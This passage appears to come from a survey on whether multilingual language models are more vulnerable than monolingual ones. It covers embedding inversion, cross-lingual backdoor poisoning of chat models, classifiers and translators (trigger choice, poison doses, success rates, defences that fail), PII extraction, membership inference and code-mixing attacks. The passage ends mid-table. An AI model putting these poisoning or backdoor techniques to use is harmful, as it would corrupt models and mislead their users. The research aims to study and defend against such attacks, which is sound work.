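In English, GTR leaked less than every other encoder in the table. It also leaked the least on a second English collection, scoring 38.3 compared with 39.9 for mBERT and 43.4 for mT5. These same-language comparisons favour the monolingual encoder, unlike the strong result against GTR in the earlier study. But GTR's developers had trained it further for search, whereas mBERT and mT5 are general-purpose models, so the training goal could explain the difference. The narrower gaps could also be due to chance, since there were only 200 test texts. In German, GTR was less than two points behind mBERT and mT5, a much smaller gap than the twofold one between GTR and ME5. The German scores were low because the German generator was poor, scoring only 24.8 on the attacker's own embeddings, compared with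 54.5 for English.

*ALGEN* also tests noise as a defence. In the earlier study, noise at *λ* = 0.01 had protected GTR but not ME5. Against the attack in *ALGEN*, the same amount of noise reduced recovery by 8% for GTR, 9% for mT5 and 4% for mBERT on one collection. Of the three encoders, GTR benefited most on a second collection and least on a third. These tests use a weaker attack and leave out ME5, so they don't overturn the earlier result, but they give no sign that noise generally protects monolingual encoders better than multilingual ones.

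Local differential privacy, which adds noise according to a formal privacy rule, seems to have worked, although the researchers conclude that none of the defences they tried does. On a sentiment test, its weakest setting cut recovery to 7.1 for GTR and 6.7 for mT5, close to the 6.6 for random embeddings. Classification accuracy fell from 85.5% to 84% for GTR and rose from 79.5% to 81% for mT5. The defence worked about equally well for the English encoder and the multilingual one.

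*LAGO* extends the attack to several languages at once. It links languages that have similar vocabulary or grammar and works out a conversion matrix for each one. In one version, corresponding entries in the matrices of two linked languages may differ only slightly. The other version allows larger differences but penalises them. The matrix for a language with only ten leaked texts can then draw on information from the languages linked to it.

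The gains were modest. With a generator trained on English, the best Rouge-L for French texts rose from 10.1 to 10.9 with ten leaked texts per language, from 10.4 to 12.3 with 300 and from 12.1 to 12.5 with 1,000. The experiments cover seven European languages and do not test links between dissimilar languages, so pooling data could account for some of the improvement. The researchers used one English encoder, E5-small-v2, to check that their attack beats the older one, but did not compare that encoder with multilingual ones. Comparing its scores with mT5's would not isolate the effect of the extra languages, because its embeddings contain 384 numbers, half as many as mT5's.

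## Backdoors planted in one language that work in others

The backdoor studies used to support the claim that multilingual models are more vulnerable did not attack any monolingual models, whereas the inversion studies attacked at least a few monolingual encoders. The backdoor studies therefore show how far a backdoor can spread between languages, but not whether it is easier to plant one in a multilingual model than in a monolingual one.

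### How the link reaches clean languages

Fine-tuning data for a chat model consists of pairs, each with an instruction *x* and a response *y*. If *D*ₗ is the set of pairs in language *l*, training looks for the parameters *θ* that make the given responses most probable:

*θ̂* = arg max over *θ* of Σ over languages *l* of Σ over (*x*, *y*) in *D*ₗ of log *P*(*y* | *x*; *θ*)

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds some training pairs whose instructions contain the trigger and whose responses show the unwanted behaviour. The poisoned instructions have little else in common, so the trigger is the best predictor of those responses, and training strengthens the connection between them. Clean examples seldom contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken that connection.

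The formula has one *θ* for all languages, so an adjustment made for Spanish examples can also affect Portuguese. A backdoor carries over most easily when its trigger looks the same in both languages, as a company name might. A translated trigger is harder because the model has to respond to the translation as it does to the original, which depends on how similarly it represents the two languages. When He and colleagues used the same English trigger in every language, three of their four attacks on BLOOM succeeded more than 95% of the time on average, which they reported was 35% higher than with translated triggers.

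### Two poisoned languages and ten clean ones

For their main experiments in *TUBA*, He and colleagues fine-tuned the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM on 5,000 examples in each of 12 languages, six European and six Asian. In one or two of the languages, they poisoned 20% of the examples, which was 1.7% or 3.3% of all the fine-tuning data. The trigger was a short, ordinary sentence at the end of the instruction, which they translated into each test language.

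They planted four behaviours in separate experiments: a fixed insult, a refusal in English, a refusal in the user's language, and a mention of a defunct airline. For the insult and the airline, an attack counted as successful if the planted words appeared in the response. For the refusals, an automated judge assessed the responses, which were machine-translated into English where necessary.

When one language was poisoned, the insult appeared in over 99% of triggered tests in that language. It spread to other languages mainly when the poisoned language was Russian, Japanese, Vietnamese or Chinese. Poisoning two languages spread it more effectively. The table shows attack success rates after He and colleagues poisoned Spanish and Indonesian.

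| Test language | Insult | Refusal in English | Refusal in user's language | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (poisoned) | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Indonesian (poisoned) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| English | 95.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% | 99.8% |
| Portuguese | 96.3% | 99.8% | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| French | 98.7% | 99.2% | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| Vietnamese | 99.8% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 99.2% |
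| Chinese | 92.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Russian | 46.8% | 82.3% | 32.0% | 2.0% |
| German | 0.0% | 60.2% | 21.5% | 1.7% |
| Japanese | 8.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Thai | 0.5% | 14.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Korean | 2.0% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

For the insult and the airline, most languages are close to either 100% or zero, so an average describes few of them. The paper's averages also include the two poisoned languages, Spanish and Indonesian. Without them, the average falls from 61.6% to 53.9% for the insult and from 58.5% to 50.2% for the airline. Seven languages exceed 90% in three of the four columns, but two of the seven are the poisoned languages.

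He and colleagues say the figures at the bottom of the table are low because BLOOM's pretraining data didn't include those five languages. This explanation fits the table, but not their finding that Russian and Japanese were among the best languages to poison. A backdoor planted in a language the model knows poorly may still work in other languages, but only in those the model knows well, though the experiments don't settle this.

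The backdoors were hard to notice from ordinary performance because no language's score fell by more than 3.7 percentage points on four standard benchmarks. Even when only 5% of the examples in each of two languages were poisoned, or 0.8% of all the data, the English refusal still appeared in more than 65% of triggered tests on average.

### Where the 99% figure comes from

He and colleagues also attacked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They trained each model on data in a single language, with 20% of the examples poisoned. The same number of poisoned examples in one language made up only 1.7% of BLOOM's fine-tuning data, so the results can't be compared directly with BLOOM's.

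The planted behaviour was a refusal in the user's language, and the trigger was again translated. On average across the 12 languages, GPT-4o refused in 99.5% of triggered tests after poisoning in French and 99.7% after poisoning in Chinese. This is very strong evidence that a backdoor planted in one language can work in others, including those written in a different script.

The paper's most quoted figure, an average success rate of 99% across 26 languages, comes from a different test. He and colleagues kept the instruction and the trigger in the poisoned language, French or Chinese, and told GPT-4o to respond in another language. Success exceeded 98% in every language except Yoruba, where it was 95.7% with French and 88.7% with Chinese. They call this a more challenging scenario, but it was easier in one respect, because GPT-4o received the trigger in the language it had been trained on.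 The test shows that the refusal comes out in whatever language the user requests, but not that speakers of 26 languages could set off the backdoor in their own language. The 12-language test is better evidence on that question.

Four rewordings of the trigger sentence also activated the backdoor in GPT-4o, with attack success rates above 95%. He et al. take this as a sign that the backdoor responds to the sentence's meaning and not just to particular words. That would make the backdoor easier to discover, because users might write a similar sentence by chance and receive an unexplained refusal.

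### Do stronger models spread backdoors more readily?

He and colleagues conclude that more powerful models are more susceptible to this transfer. Their best evidence is a comparison of two OpenAI models poisoned in the same way. With English as the poisoned language, average success rose from 70.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 97.0% for GPT-4o. With Thai, success in the other languages rose from 3.7% to 95.0%. Size had a similar effect within the BLOOM family. For refusals in the user's language, average success for the largest version was almost twice that for the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

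All three English-centred models were susceptible to some degree after fine-tuning on the same 12 languages. Gemma was more susceptible than BLOOM to every attack and averaged 95% on three of them, although BLOOM's developers had deliberately trained it on many languages. A backdoor can therefore spread across languages without a multilingual pretraining set.

Llama 3 does not fit the trend. It beats Gemma on several public benchmarks, yet the insult and the English refusal appeared less than 12% of the time on average, and rarely even in the poisoned languages. This is partly because Llama 3 tended to produce them in the user's language, which the original measure did not count. Counting those responses raised its rate considerably, but the rate was still lower than the other models'. How well a model connects the languages in question would explain the OpenAI results better than how powerful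 it is, but He and colleagues did not measure that connection separately.

A later attempt to reproduce the transfer failed. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), which re-ran several published attacks, tried a simplified version of this one on Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) and Qwen3-4B. The researchers poisoned 200 of 2,000 examples in English or Chinese, then tested the other languages. The attack had a 0% success rate in all 24 combinations of model, method, poisoned language and test language.

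This is weaker counter-evidence than it looks. In the three-billion-parameter Llama, the English backdoor worked at most 1% of the time in English, so there was almost no effect that could spread to other languages. The Chinese backdoor is more informative, because it worked much more often in Chinese and still did not spread. But the re-test planted a brand name from a single language, which He and colleagues had also found hard to spread in BLOOM. The survey contrasts its success rates of zero with the rates above 90% that He and colleagues obtained with larger models and more poisoned examples. The two sets of results are compatible if transfer requires a larger model or more poisoned examples.

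### Defences and their uneven effect

He and colleagues tried four defences on BLOOM after poisoning its Spanish and Indonesian training data. The averages below cover all 12 languages, except that the ONION figures omit Chinese.

| Defence | Insult | Refusal in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 74.7% |
| ONION, which deletes suspicious words from the input | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| Further training on clean examples | 53.9% | 71.4% |
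| BEEAR, which targets the backdoor in the model's internal representations | 54.7% | 53.0% |
| CleanGen, which checks the output against a second model | 0.0% | 1.0% |

ONION's effect is slightly smaller than it appears in the table, because the undefended averages without Chinese are 58.8% and 72.4%. Only CleanGen stopped the attacks, and it needs a second model without a backdoor. When He and colleagues used a second model with a different backdoor, CleanGen suppressed the first backdoor but let the second one through 55% to 61% of the time. They consider the need for a clean model impractical, since a developer who already had one would have little reason to train on untrusted data.

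On GPT-4o, a proprietary model, the ONION defence reduced average attack success only to 89.3% after poisoning in French and 82.9% after poisoning in Chinese. Its effect differed greatly by language. After poisoning in Chinese, it lowered success from 97.7% to 58.0% in English and from 97.3% to 47.7% in Japanese, but only from 99.3% to 99.0% in Indonesian. A company that tested the defence only in English would overestimate how well it protects Indonesian users. However, Japanese was better protected than English, so the problem isn't simply that the defence was designed for English.

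### Toxicity classifiers in six languages

The English-centred Gemma also did worst in a smaller study of content filters, *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!* (2025). Beniwal, Panda and Singh fine-tuned Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, the last of which was built for multilingual use, to rate the toxicity of sentences in English, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. They poisoned one language at a time by adding a trigger to 600, 800 or 1,000 neutral sentences and labelling them toxic. They report these amounts as 2.5%, 3.3% and 4.2% of the training data, which implies that they tampered with 15% to 25% of the examples in the poisoned language.

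The table is based on their results for the trigger "cf". In each cell, the first figure is the average success rate in the poisoned language, and the second is the average in the other five.

| Model | 2.5% poisoned | 3.3% poisoned | 4.2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 96% / 58% | 98% / 66% | 89% / 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% / 4% | 56% / 11% | 88% / 9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 73% / 2% | 75% / 1% | 75% / 1% |

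Beniwal and colleagues report average cross-lingual transfer of 71.6% for Gemma, 18.38% for Llama and 13.48% for Aya at the middle dose. These averages include the language in which the researchers planted the backdoor. Aya, the model built for multilingual use, had the least transfer of the three. Its backdoor worked well in the poisoned language but barely transferred to the others.

Transfer also depended on which language was poisoned. At the middle dose, Gemma models poisoned in English misclassified 92.6% of triggered Hindi sentences. When Hindi was poisoned instead, the attack succeeded on 86.6% of triggered sentences in Hindi but no more than 1.8% in any other language. Beniwal and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mainly on a model's architecture and the mix of languages in its pretraining data. But they tested only three models, which differ in many ways, so they can't separate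 those causes.

They also conclude that script makes little difference, because results for "cf" and for the same trigger transliterated into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, varied by less than 1%. Their detailed results for Gemma contradict this. With English poisoned at the middle dose, the backdoor seems to have transferred easily to Hindi with the Latin trigger, which had a 92.6% success rate, but not with the Devanagari one, which had a 0.4% success rate. The other five languages have identical figures for both triggers, down to the decimal, so the close overall agreement probably does not come from two independent sets of runs.

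Other figures suggest that training differed between runs. The backdoor's transfer between languages fell sharply in Gemma at the highest dose, and most of what remained came from the model poisoned in Portuguese. More poisoned data should not normally make a backdoor spread less. The untampered Gemma also classified only 64.8% of clean English sentences correctly, compared with 86.5% for the version poisoned in English at the middle dose. Beniwal and colleagues list a range of training settings but do not say which they used for each model. The ranking of the three models may therefore partly reflect how well each training run went.

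These backdoors would also have been easier to notice than those in *TUBA*. At the highest poisoning level, Aya's clean accuracy in the poisoned language was 14 to 23 percentage points lower than the untampered version's. A developer who tested the classifier in each language would have good reason to investigate.

### Malay and Javanese data, Indonesian and English errors

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained systems to translate between English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. They poisoned only the Malay–Javanese data, then tested translation from Indonesian to English. In their example, the system translates an Indonesian mention of Einstein as "Dopey Einstein". For each planted error, they translated 100 sentences containing the trigger and counted how many translations contained the planted word.

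Of almost 99 million sentence pairs, 1,024 (about 0.001%) were poisoned. Average attack success on Indonesian–English ranged from 13.1% to 19.9% across three ways of tampering. The highest rate, which the abstract rounds to 20%, came from putting poisoned Indonesian–English sentences into the Malay–Javanese collection. The attacker did not touch the official Indonesian–English data, but the system still saw poisoned sentences in Indonesian and English. The other two methods altered or replaced words in genuine Malay–Javanese pairs, so their success rates of 13% to 14% are a better measure of transfer between languages.

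Wang and colleagues explain the spread with the probability of a translation, *p*(*t* | *s*, *c*, *l*), where *t* is the translated word, *s* the source word, *c* the context and *l* a tag identifying the language. Normally the context and the tag help the system choose the right translation. With enough poisoned training data, it may learn to rely on *s* alone, so the same word produces the same error in another language.

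Their results for different triggers fit this account. In a larger test with 4,096 poisoned pairs, the attack on Indonesian–English succeeded 32.0% of the time when the trigger was a noun used in Indonesian but not in Malay, but only 0.3% of the time when the goal was to add digits to a number. Numbers look the same in all the languages with Latin script, so the training data contained many correct examples that counteracted the poison.

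The trigger's script again limited how far the backdoor spread. When Wang and colleagues poisoned Tamil–Javanese data using triggers in Tamil script, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on that pair, about 62% when translating from Tamil into English or Indonesian, and 0% from English into Indonesian. Script is not always a barrier, since translated triggers worked almost perfectly on GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is much more capable than these translation systems.

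### Reach is not the same as ease of planting

The models closest to monolingual in the two chatbot-model studies are Llama and Gemma, which are English-centred, but the researchers fine-tuned them on six or 12 languages. Wang and colleagues cite earlier successful attacks on systems that translate between just two languages, but their main results don't include such a system trained on comparable data.

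The studies establish that a multilingual model can expose its users to data that a model built only for their languages would not include. Someone building an Indonesian–English translator has no reason to collect Malay–Javanese sentences, but poison hidden in those sentences can reach Indonesian–English users through a system that covers all four languages. A company that replaces several monolingual models with one multilingual model also gives a successful attacker more users to affect. Aya's results suggest that the size of these disadvantages varies greatly between models.

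Researchers could also test whether backdoors are easier to plant in a multilingual model than in an English-only one. They could add the same poisoned English examples to both models' training data, then compare how often the backdoor works in English. They would need small doses, because at the dose used in *TUBA*, BLOOM's backdoors already worked over 99% of the time in the poisoned language. If both models had success rates that high, the test could not show which was easier to backdoor.

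They would also have to decide whether an equal dose means the same number of poisoned examples or the same share of the training data. The title of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gives a reason not to rely on the share. The main experiments described here used between 600 and 2,000 poisoned examples, which made up from 0.001% to 20% of the training data. If the share matters more, the same 1,000 examples should do less harm in a larger multilingual dataset, but if the number matters more, the extra clean text gives a multilingual model little protection.

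Some attacks depend on the model handling more than one language. In *BadLingual* (2025), the trigger is the language of the input, so the backdoor affects only people who write in that language. Such an attack could target a linguistic minority, and a developer who tested only in English would not see it.

Too little training in other languages can also make a model vulnerable. In *Why Do Non-English Languages Exhibit Higher Vulnerability to Data Poisoning Attacks*, a poster at the NDSS security symposium in 2026, Kakebayashi and Mori poisoned image generators with mismatched pictures and English captions. Stable Diffusion v2 was more vulnerable when prompted in any of the nine other languages tested than in English. They traced this to text encoders trained mainly on English. Training the encoder further on Indonesian and Japanese reduced the attack's success rate with 100 poisoned examples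 from 29.8% to 0.8% in Indonesian and from 24.9% to 1.2% in Japanese, close to the 0.8% for English.

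## Memorised training data in multilingual models

An attacker who can't tamper with a model's training data may still be able to find out what was in it. Language models memorise some of their training text, including email addresses and phone numbers, and researchers have measured this memorisation in dozens of languages. No known study runs the same attack on a monolingual and a multilingual model trained in comparable ways. The closest study found that English-centred models mostly leaked more personal data than multilingual models with English prompts, and usually less with translated ones.

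### Two ways to attack training data

In an extraction attack, the attacker gives the model the start of a text and sees whether it continues word for word. Researchers split a training text into a prefix *p* and a suffix *s*, have the model choose the most probable next token (a word or word piece) at each step, and count a success if the output matches *s*. The extraction rate is the share of texts for which this works. A looser measure is the probability the model gives to the true suffix, whether or not it would produce it:

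log *P*(*s* | *p*) = Σ over tokens *r* of log *P*(*s*ᵣ | *p*, *s*₁, …, *s*ᵣ₋₁)

The test measures what a model has stored, which may be more than an attacker could extract, because someone who has the exact prefix often has the rest of the page too. The rate also depends on model size and the prompt. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that larger models memorised more, and that much of the memorised text came out only after a particular prefix.

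In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If a clinic trained a model on its patients' records, a correct answer reveals that someone was a patient there. Most attacks rely on models giving higher probabilities to text they were trained on. But some text is easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on it, so a simple probability cut-off produces many false alarms, as *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) points out.

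Membership inference attacks are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that attacks on pretraining data barely beat guessing in most settings, for models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They attribute this to training on very large datasets for only a few passes, and to the unclear boundary between seen and unseen text. Where attacks had seemed to work, the seen and unseen texts often came from different periods, so the attacks may have been detecting when the texts were written.

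### Personal data from English-centred and multilingual models

*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) tests one attack for extracting personally identifiable information (PII) on seven models. The researchers took English web passages preceding 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers in the Pile, a public training collection. They gave each model the 200 tokens before each item, and the model had to reproduce the item exactly. They then repeated the attack with the prompts machine-translated into French, Italian, Spanish and German.

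The first three models in the table are English-centred, and Nazare and colleagues class the other four as multilingual. The figures are the numbers of items recovered.

| Model | Handles, English | Handles, French | Emails, English | Emails, French | Phones, English | Phones, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 505 | 228 | 267 | 42 | 138 | 3 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 694 | 236 | 442 | 70 | 256 | 4 |
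| GPT-J 6B | 1,020 | 426 | 726 | 121 | 495 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 340 | 255 | 167 | 78 | 161 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 548 | 492 | 329 | 195 | 388 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 468 | 395 | 242 | 136 | 197 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 591 | 479 | 328 | 210 | 285 | 54 |

With English prompts, the English-centred GPT-J leaked 15.5% of the email addresses, while Qwen2.5 7B, a multilingual model of similar size, leaked 7.0%. In the other pairs of similarly sized models, the English-centred model also leaked more handles and emails, but both Llama models, which are multilingual, leaked more phone numbers than the GPT-Neo models closest to them in size.

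These English results are weak evidence that multilingual training protects personal data, because a model can't memorise text it wasn't trained on. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on the Pile, but nobody outside Meta and Alibaba knows whether Llama and Qwen were trained on the same passages.

Translating the prompts changed the ranking of the models. French prompts recovered only about 16% as many emails as English ones from the English-centred models, compared with 47% to 64% from the multilingual models. Nazare and colleagues conclude that privacy tests in one language underestimate the risk. Their figures support this less clearly than it seems, because the original English prompts recovered the most items from every model. An attacker able to choose the language would start with English, and an English test would find the most leaks.

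Translated prompts would increase the risk if they extracted items that the English prompts missed, or if they got past a filter that only recognises English requests. The study didn't test a filter. It describes its percentages as the share of English leaks that also appeared in another language, but each is just the number of leaks in that language divided by the number in English, so the percentages don't show whether the same items leaked.

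Nazare and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in multilingual models to shared internal representations of translated text. They measured the similarity between the representations of translated prompts and their English originals, but only in the four multilingual models. For Twitter handles, the average similarity for French, Italian and Spanish was 0.67 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.38 in Llama 3.2 3B, yet the Llama model retained a larger share of its leaks in all four languages. Something else must be contributing, and the prompts themselves are an obvious candidate.

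### Memory or a good guess

A prompt can give the answer away. If a passage about Anna Berg breaks off just before her email address, a model that has never seen the passage might still guess anna.berg@gmail.com. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how often this explains a supposed leak. Their basic measure is the longest unbroken string that the prompt and the target share, as a fraction of the target's length:

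*c*(*s*, *p*) = LCS(*s*, *p*) / |*s*|

If the prompt contains the fax number 555 0142 and the target is the phone number 555 0143, the two share six consecutive digits out of seven, so *c* is 0.86.

The researchers tested three multilingual models from the mGPT family in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers correctly. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. When they kept only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. When the overlap was high, the model could also complete addresses that were not in its training data.

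Filtering probably understates memorisation, because it removes memorised addresses that happen to match their owners' names along with the guesses. But guessing is a serious problem for comparisons between languages. Email addresses use Latin letters, so a prompt in French or Spanish tends to contain more of the address than one in Arabic or Thai. A language can therefore appear to leak more because its names are easier to turn into addresses.

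The same problem affects the comparison between English-centred and multilingual models. Nazare and colleagues note that Twitter handles are often repeated near the place where the model has to produce them, and a handle survives translation unchanged. A model that reads French well can copy it from a French prompt without having memorised anything. That would fit the results, since recovery after translation was highest for handles and lowest for phone numbers. Rewording the English prompts cut the recovery of handles and emails to between a quarter and a third. This suggests that the exact wording matters, but it doesn't rule out copying, because rewording can also remove the cue to copy.

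Luo and colleagues also ran eight membership-inference attacks on passages containing email addresses in 25 languages. The AUROCs fell between 0.50 and 0.60, and English averaged 0.525 on the 13-billion-parameter model. These scores may overstate the attacks' success, because the researchers subtracted any AUROC below 0.5 from 1, so 0.48 became 0.52. With about 980 passages per language, split evenly between seen and unseen, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.515. The attacks therefore reveal almost nothing about which passages mGPT saw, in English or any other language.

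### Less text, more memorisation?

*Shared Path*, an earlier study by the same group (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested whether lower-resourced languages are especially exposed, as might be expected when a model has fewer examples from which to learn general patterns. The study covered 95 languages, using mGPT and mT5. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 passages per language from the models' training data and prompted the models to produce the next 15 tokens (mGPT) or masked tokens (mT5). With the longest prompts, the exact extraction rate was 1.56% for the 13-billion-parameter mGPT, 0.32% for the 1.3-billion version and 0.25% to 0.90% for the mT5 models.

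The ordinary correlation between a language's amount of training text and its extraction rate was weak, from −0.13 to 0.22 across the models. The researchers then compared only languages that a model represents similarly. For each pair of linked languages *i* and *j*, they took the difference in memorisation *m* and the difference in training tokens *t*:

*ρ* = Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ)(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ) / √[Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ)² · Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)²]

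If a model is trained on less Azerbaijani than Turkish but memorises more of it, that pair pushes *ρ*, the correlation between amount of training text and memorisation, towards −1. For the largest mGPT, *ρ* was −0.78 when memorisation was measured by the probability the model gave to the true suffix, but only −0.13 when it was measured by exact extraction. Luo and colleagues conclude that, among similar languages, those with less training text tend to be memorised more.

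The pattern is reasonably clear for mGPT and mostly absent from mT5, where *ρ* for exact extraction ranged from −0.15 to 0.12. The researchers chose the cut-off for "similar" separately for each model, although they report that the trend holds across a range of cut-offs. Fifteen tokens cover more words in some languages than in others, so the task is uneven across languages. The study did not attack any monolingual models.

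Two other studies find no simple link between memorisation and a language's resources. *MADLAD-400* (2023) tested a translation model with three billion parameters and found no memorisation in 257 of 370 languages in one set of training data and 130 of 146 in another. Some lower-resourced languages had higher rates, but there was no strong correlation. In *Memorization is Language-Sensitive* (2025), Satvaty, Visman and colleagues tested Pythia models of several sizes on parallel texts and reported that extraction depended more on whether the text appeared in pretraining or fine-tuning than on the language's resources alone. They describe the work as a study of multilingual models, but Pythia was trained on the Pile and is closer to an English-centred model.

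Monolingual models in different languages also leak different amounts of training data. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) fine-tuned separate English, Spanish, French and Italian models on medical sentences drawn from a sample of 10,000. Given five-word prompts, the English text generator repeated fewer than 1,000 distinct passages, the French one about 1,200, the Spanish one over 6,000 and the Italian one over 8,000. Membership inference on a second set of models gave a different order, with 59% accuracy for English, 51% to 54% for Spanish and Italian, and 50% for French, which is no better than guessing.

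Mishra and colleagues attribute these differences to features of the languages, such as how repetitive their text is. But each test used only one pretrained model per language, so the differences could just as easily come from the models. Mishra and colleagues also call Spanish more resilient, which is hard to reconcile with its 6,000 extracted passages. The results do show that gaps between languages aren't limited to multilingual models, which the researchers left for future work.

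### Differential privacy and shared representations

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the finished model. Let *D* and *D*′ be training sets that differ by one example, and let *M* be a training procedure with some randomness. The procedure is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes *Y*:

*P*(*M*(*D*) ∈ *Y*) ≤ *e*^*ε* · *P*(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *Y*)

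At *ε* = 0, the example makes no difference, so nobody can tell whether it was in the training data. At *ε* = 1, it can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2.7. At *ε* = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000, which is a much weaker guarantee.

Rust and Søgaard (2023), in *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, argue that a model can in theory be differentially private while representing all its languages in the same way and performing equally well in each. They consider an ideal case in which every training sentence appears in several languages and the model gives all its translations identical representations at every layer. They argue that, with random initialisation and training that has fully converged, removing one version of a sentence leaves the distribution of possible models unchanged because its translations remain in the data, so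 the model is differentially private.

The researchers acknowledge that these conditions rarely hold in practice. Even if the conditions held, the guarantee would cover individual examples and not the facts in them. In their illustration, an attacker could still obtain a social security number from the model but couldn't tell which language's text had leaked it. The proof is therefore a poor argument that adding languages keeps personal data safe.

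They fine-tuned XLM-R base to label parts of speech and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained on seven languages and tested on seven others. They added noise during training to reach *ε* = 1, 3, 8, 15 or 30, and also trained without privacy protection. Accuracy fell as privacy became stricter (lower *ε*). On the second task at *ε* = 1, they found no settings that made the model substantially better than guessing.

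Rust and Søgaard also checked how closely the languages were aligned, partly by testing how often a sentence's nearest match in another language was its translation. Alignment was best without privacy, second best at *ε* = 1, and worse at the levels in between. It may have been good at *ε* = 1 because XLM-R's languages were already well aligned before fine-tuning and the noisy training changed little. The added noise protected only the fine-tuning examples, not the web text XLM-R had learned from earlier. Rust and Søgaard did not test the protection with an extraction or membership-inference attack.

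## Attacks that change or mix the language of the input

An attacker can also translate a forbidden request into another language or replace parts of a sentence with foreign phrases. In 2023, GPT-4 was seriously vulnerable to requests translated into lower-resourced languages. How much translation helps attackers varies across newer tests, and in one large test from 2026, more than a third of the model configurations were easiest to attack in English. Nearly all of this work compares languages within one model, so it provides little evidence of how vulnerable an English-only model would be.

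### Sentences that mix languages

People who share two languages often mix them in one sentence, which linguists call code-mixing. In *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, Samson Tan and Shafiq Joty used code-mixing to attack the multilingual models mBERT, Unicoder and two sizes of XLM-R. They first fine-tuned each model on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attacks then replaced parts of English test sentences with equivalents from other languages.

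The word-level attack takes replacements from bilingual dictionaries and keeps only those that also occur in a translation of the whole sentence, which removes most wrong senses. The phrase-level attack lines up the sentence with its translations and swaps in matching phrases. This gives more natural sentences and more replacements to choose from. Both attacks look for the mixed version that the model gets most wrong. If *X* is the set of mixed versions, *y* the correct label, *M* the model and *L* its loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is), the attacker wants:

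*x*′ = arg max over *x* in *X* of *L*(*y*, *M*(*x*))

The table shows accuracy. The word-level attack could use 12 languages besides English and the phrase-level attack could use 14, so each attack has its own clean score.

| Model | Clean, 13 languages | Word-level attack | Clean, 15 languages | Random phrases swapped | Phrase-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 81.1% | 28.3% | 79.9% | 75.0% | 8.2% |
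| XLM-R base | 75.4% | 12.3% | 74.1% | 65.2% | 3.5% |
| mBERT | 67.5% | 9.2% | 65.7% | 59.2% | 4.5% |

Swapping phrases at random lowered the models' scores by only 5 to 9 points, so most of the drop under attack comes from searching for the worst combination. The clean scores are averages over all the test languages, but every attacked sentence was originally in English. Models fine-tuned on English usually do best in English, so the true drops are probably larger than those in the table.

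The attack gets stronger when the attacker can use more languages. When Tan and Joty raised the number of languages available to the word-level attack from 12 to 30, XLM-R large's accuracy fell from 28.3% to 8.8%. Under the phrase-level attack, with Swahili as the only added language, XLM-R base was still 38.5% accurate. This two-language result is more realistic, because hardly anyone can read a sentence that mixes English with Russian, Swahili and Chinese. Accuracy also depended on the script of the added phrases. When they were in Hindi, XLM-R large scored 61.4% with Devanagari and 42.0% with Latin letters.

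As a defence, Tan and Joty fine-tuned XLM-R base on randomly mixed versions of its training sentences, for about as many steps as before. Accuracy on the sentences from the original attack rose from 3.5% to 50.2%, but it was 12.6% when they attacked the retrained model afresh. The defence worked better against milder attacks. When the attack used only Swahili, accuracy under a fresh attack rose from 38.5% to 58.6%. With Filipino, which was not in the fine-tuning data, it rose from 37.0% to 49.1%. Clean accuracy also improved, from 74.1% to 77.1%.

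Attacks that change or mix languages don't allow a fair comparison between multilingual and English-only models. If the English-only model BERT made mistakes on a half-Chinese sentence, that would show only that it can't read Chinese.

### Foreign words and abuse filters

Comparing multilingual and monolingual models makes more sense for abuse filters, because the abuse can stay in the filter's own language while the attacker adds foreign words as a distraction. *No offence, Bert* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2023) added friendly words to abusive messages and recorded each filter's toxicity score for the result, from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counted as a success for the attacker. The table compares the effect of adding nine words in the language of the message with that of adding nine in another language.

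| Filter | No added words | Same language | Another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, based on XLM-R | 0.97 | 0.41 (English) | 0.46 (Turkish), 0.38 (Spanish), 0.37 (Russian) |
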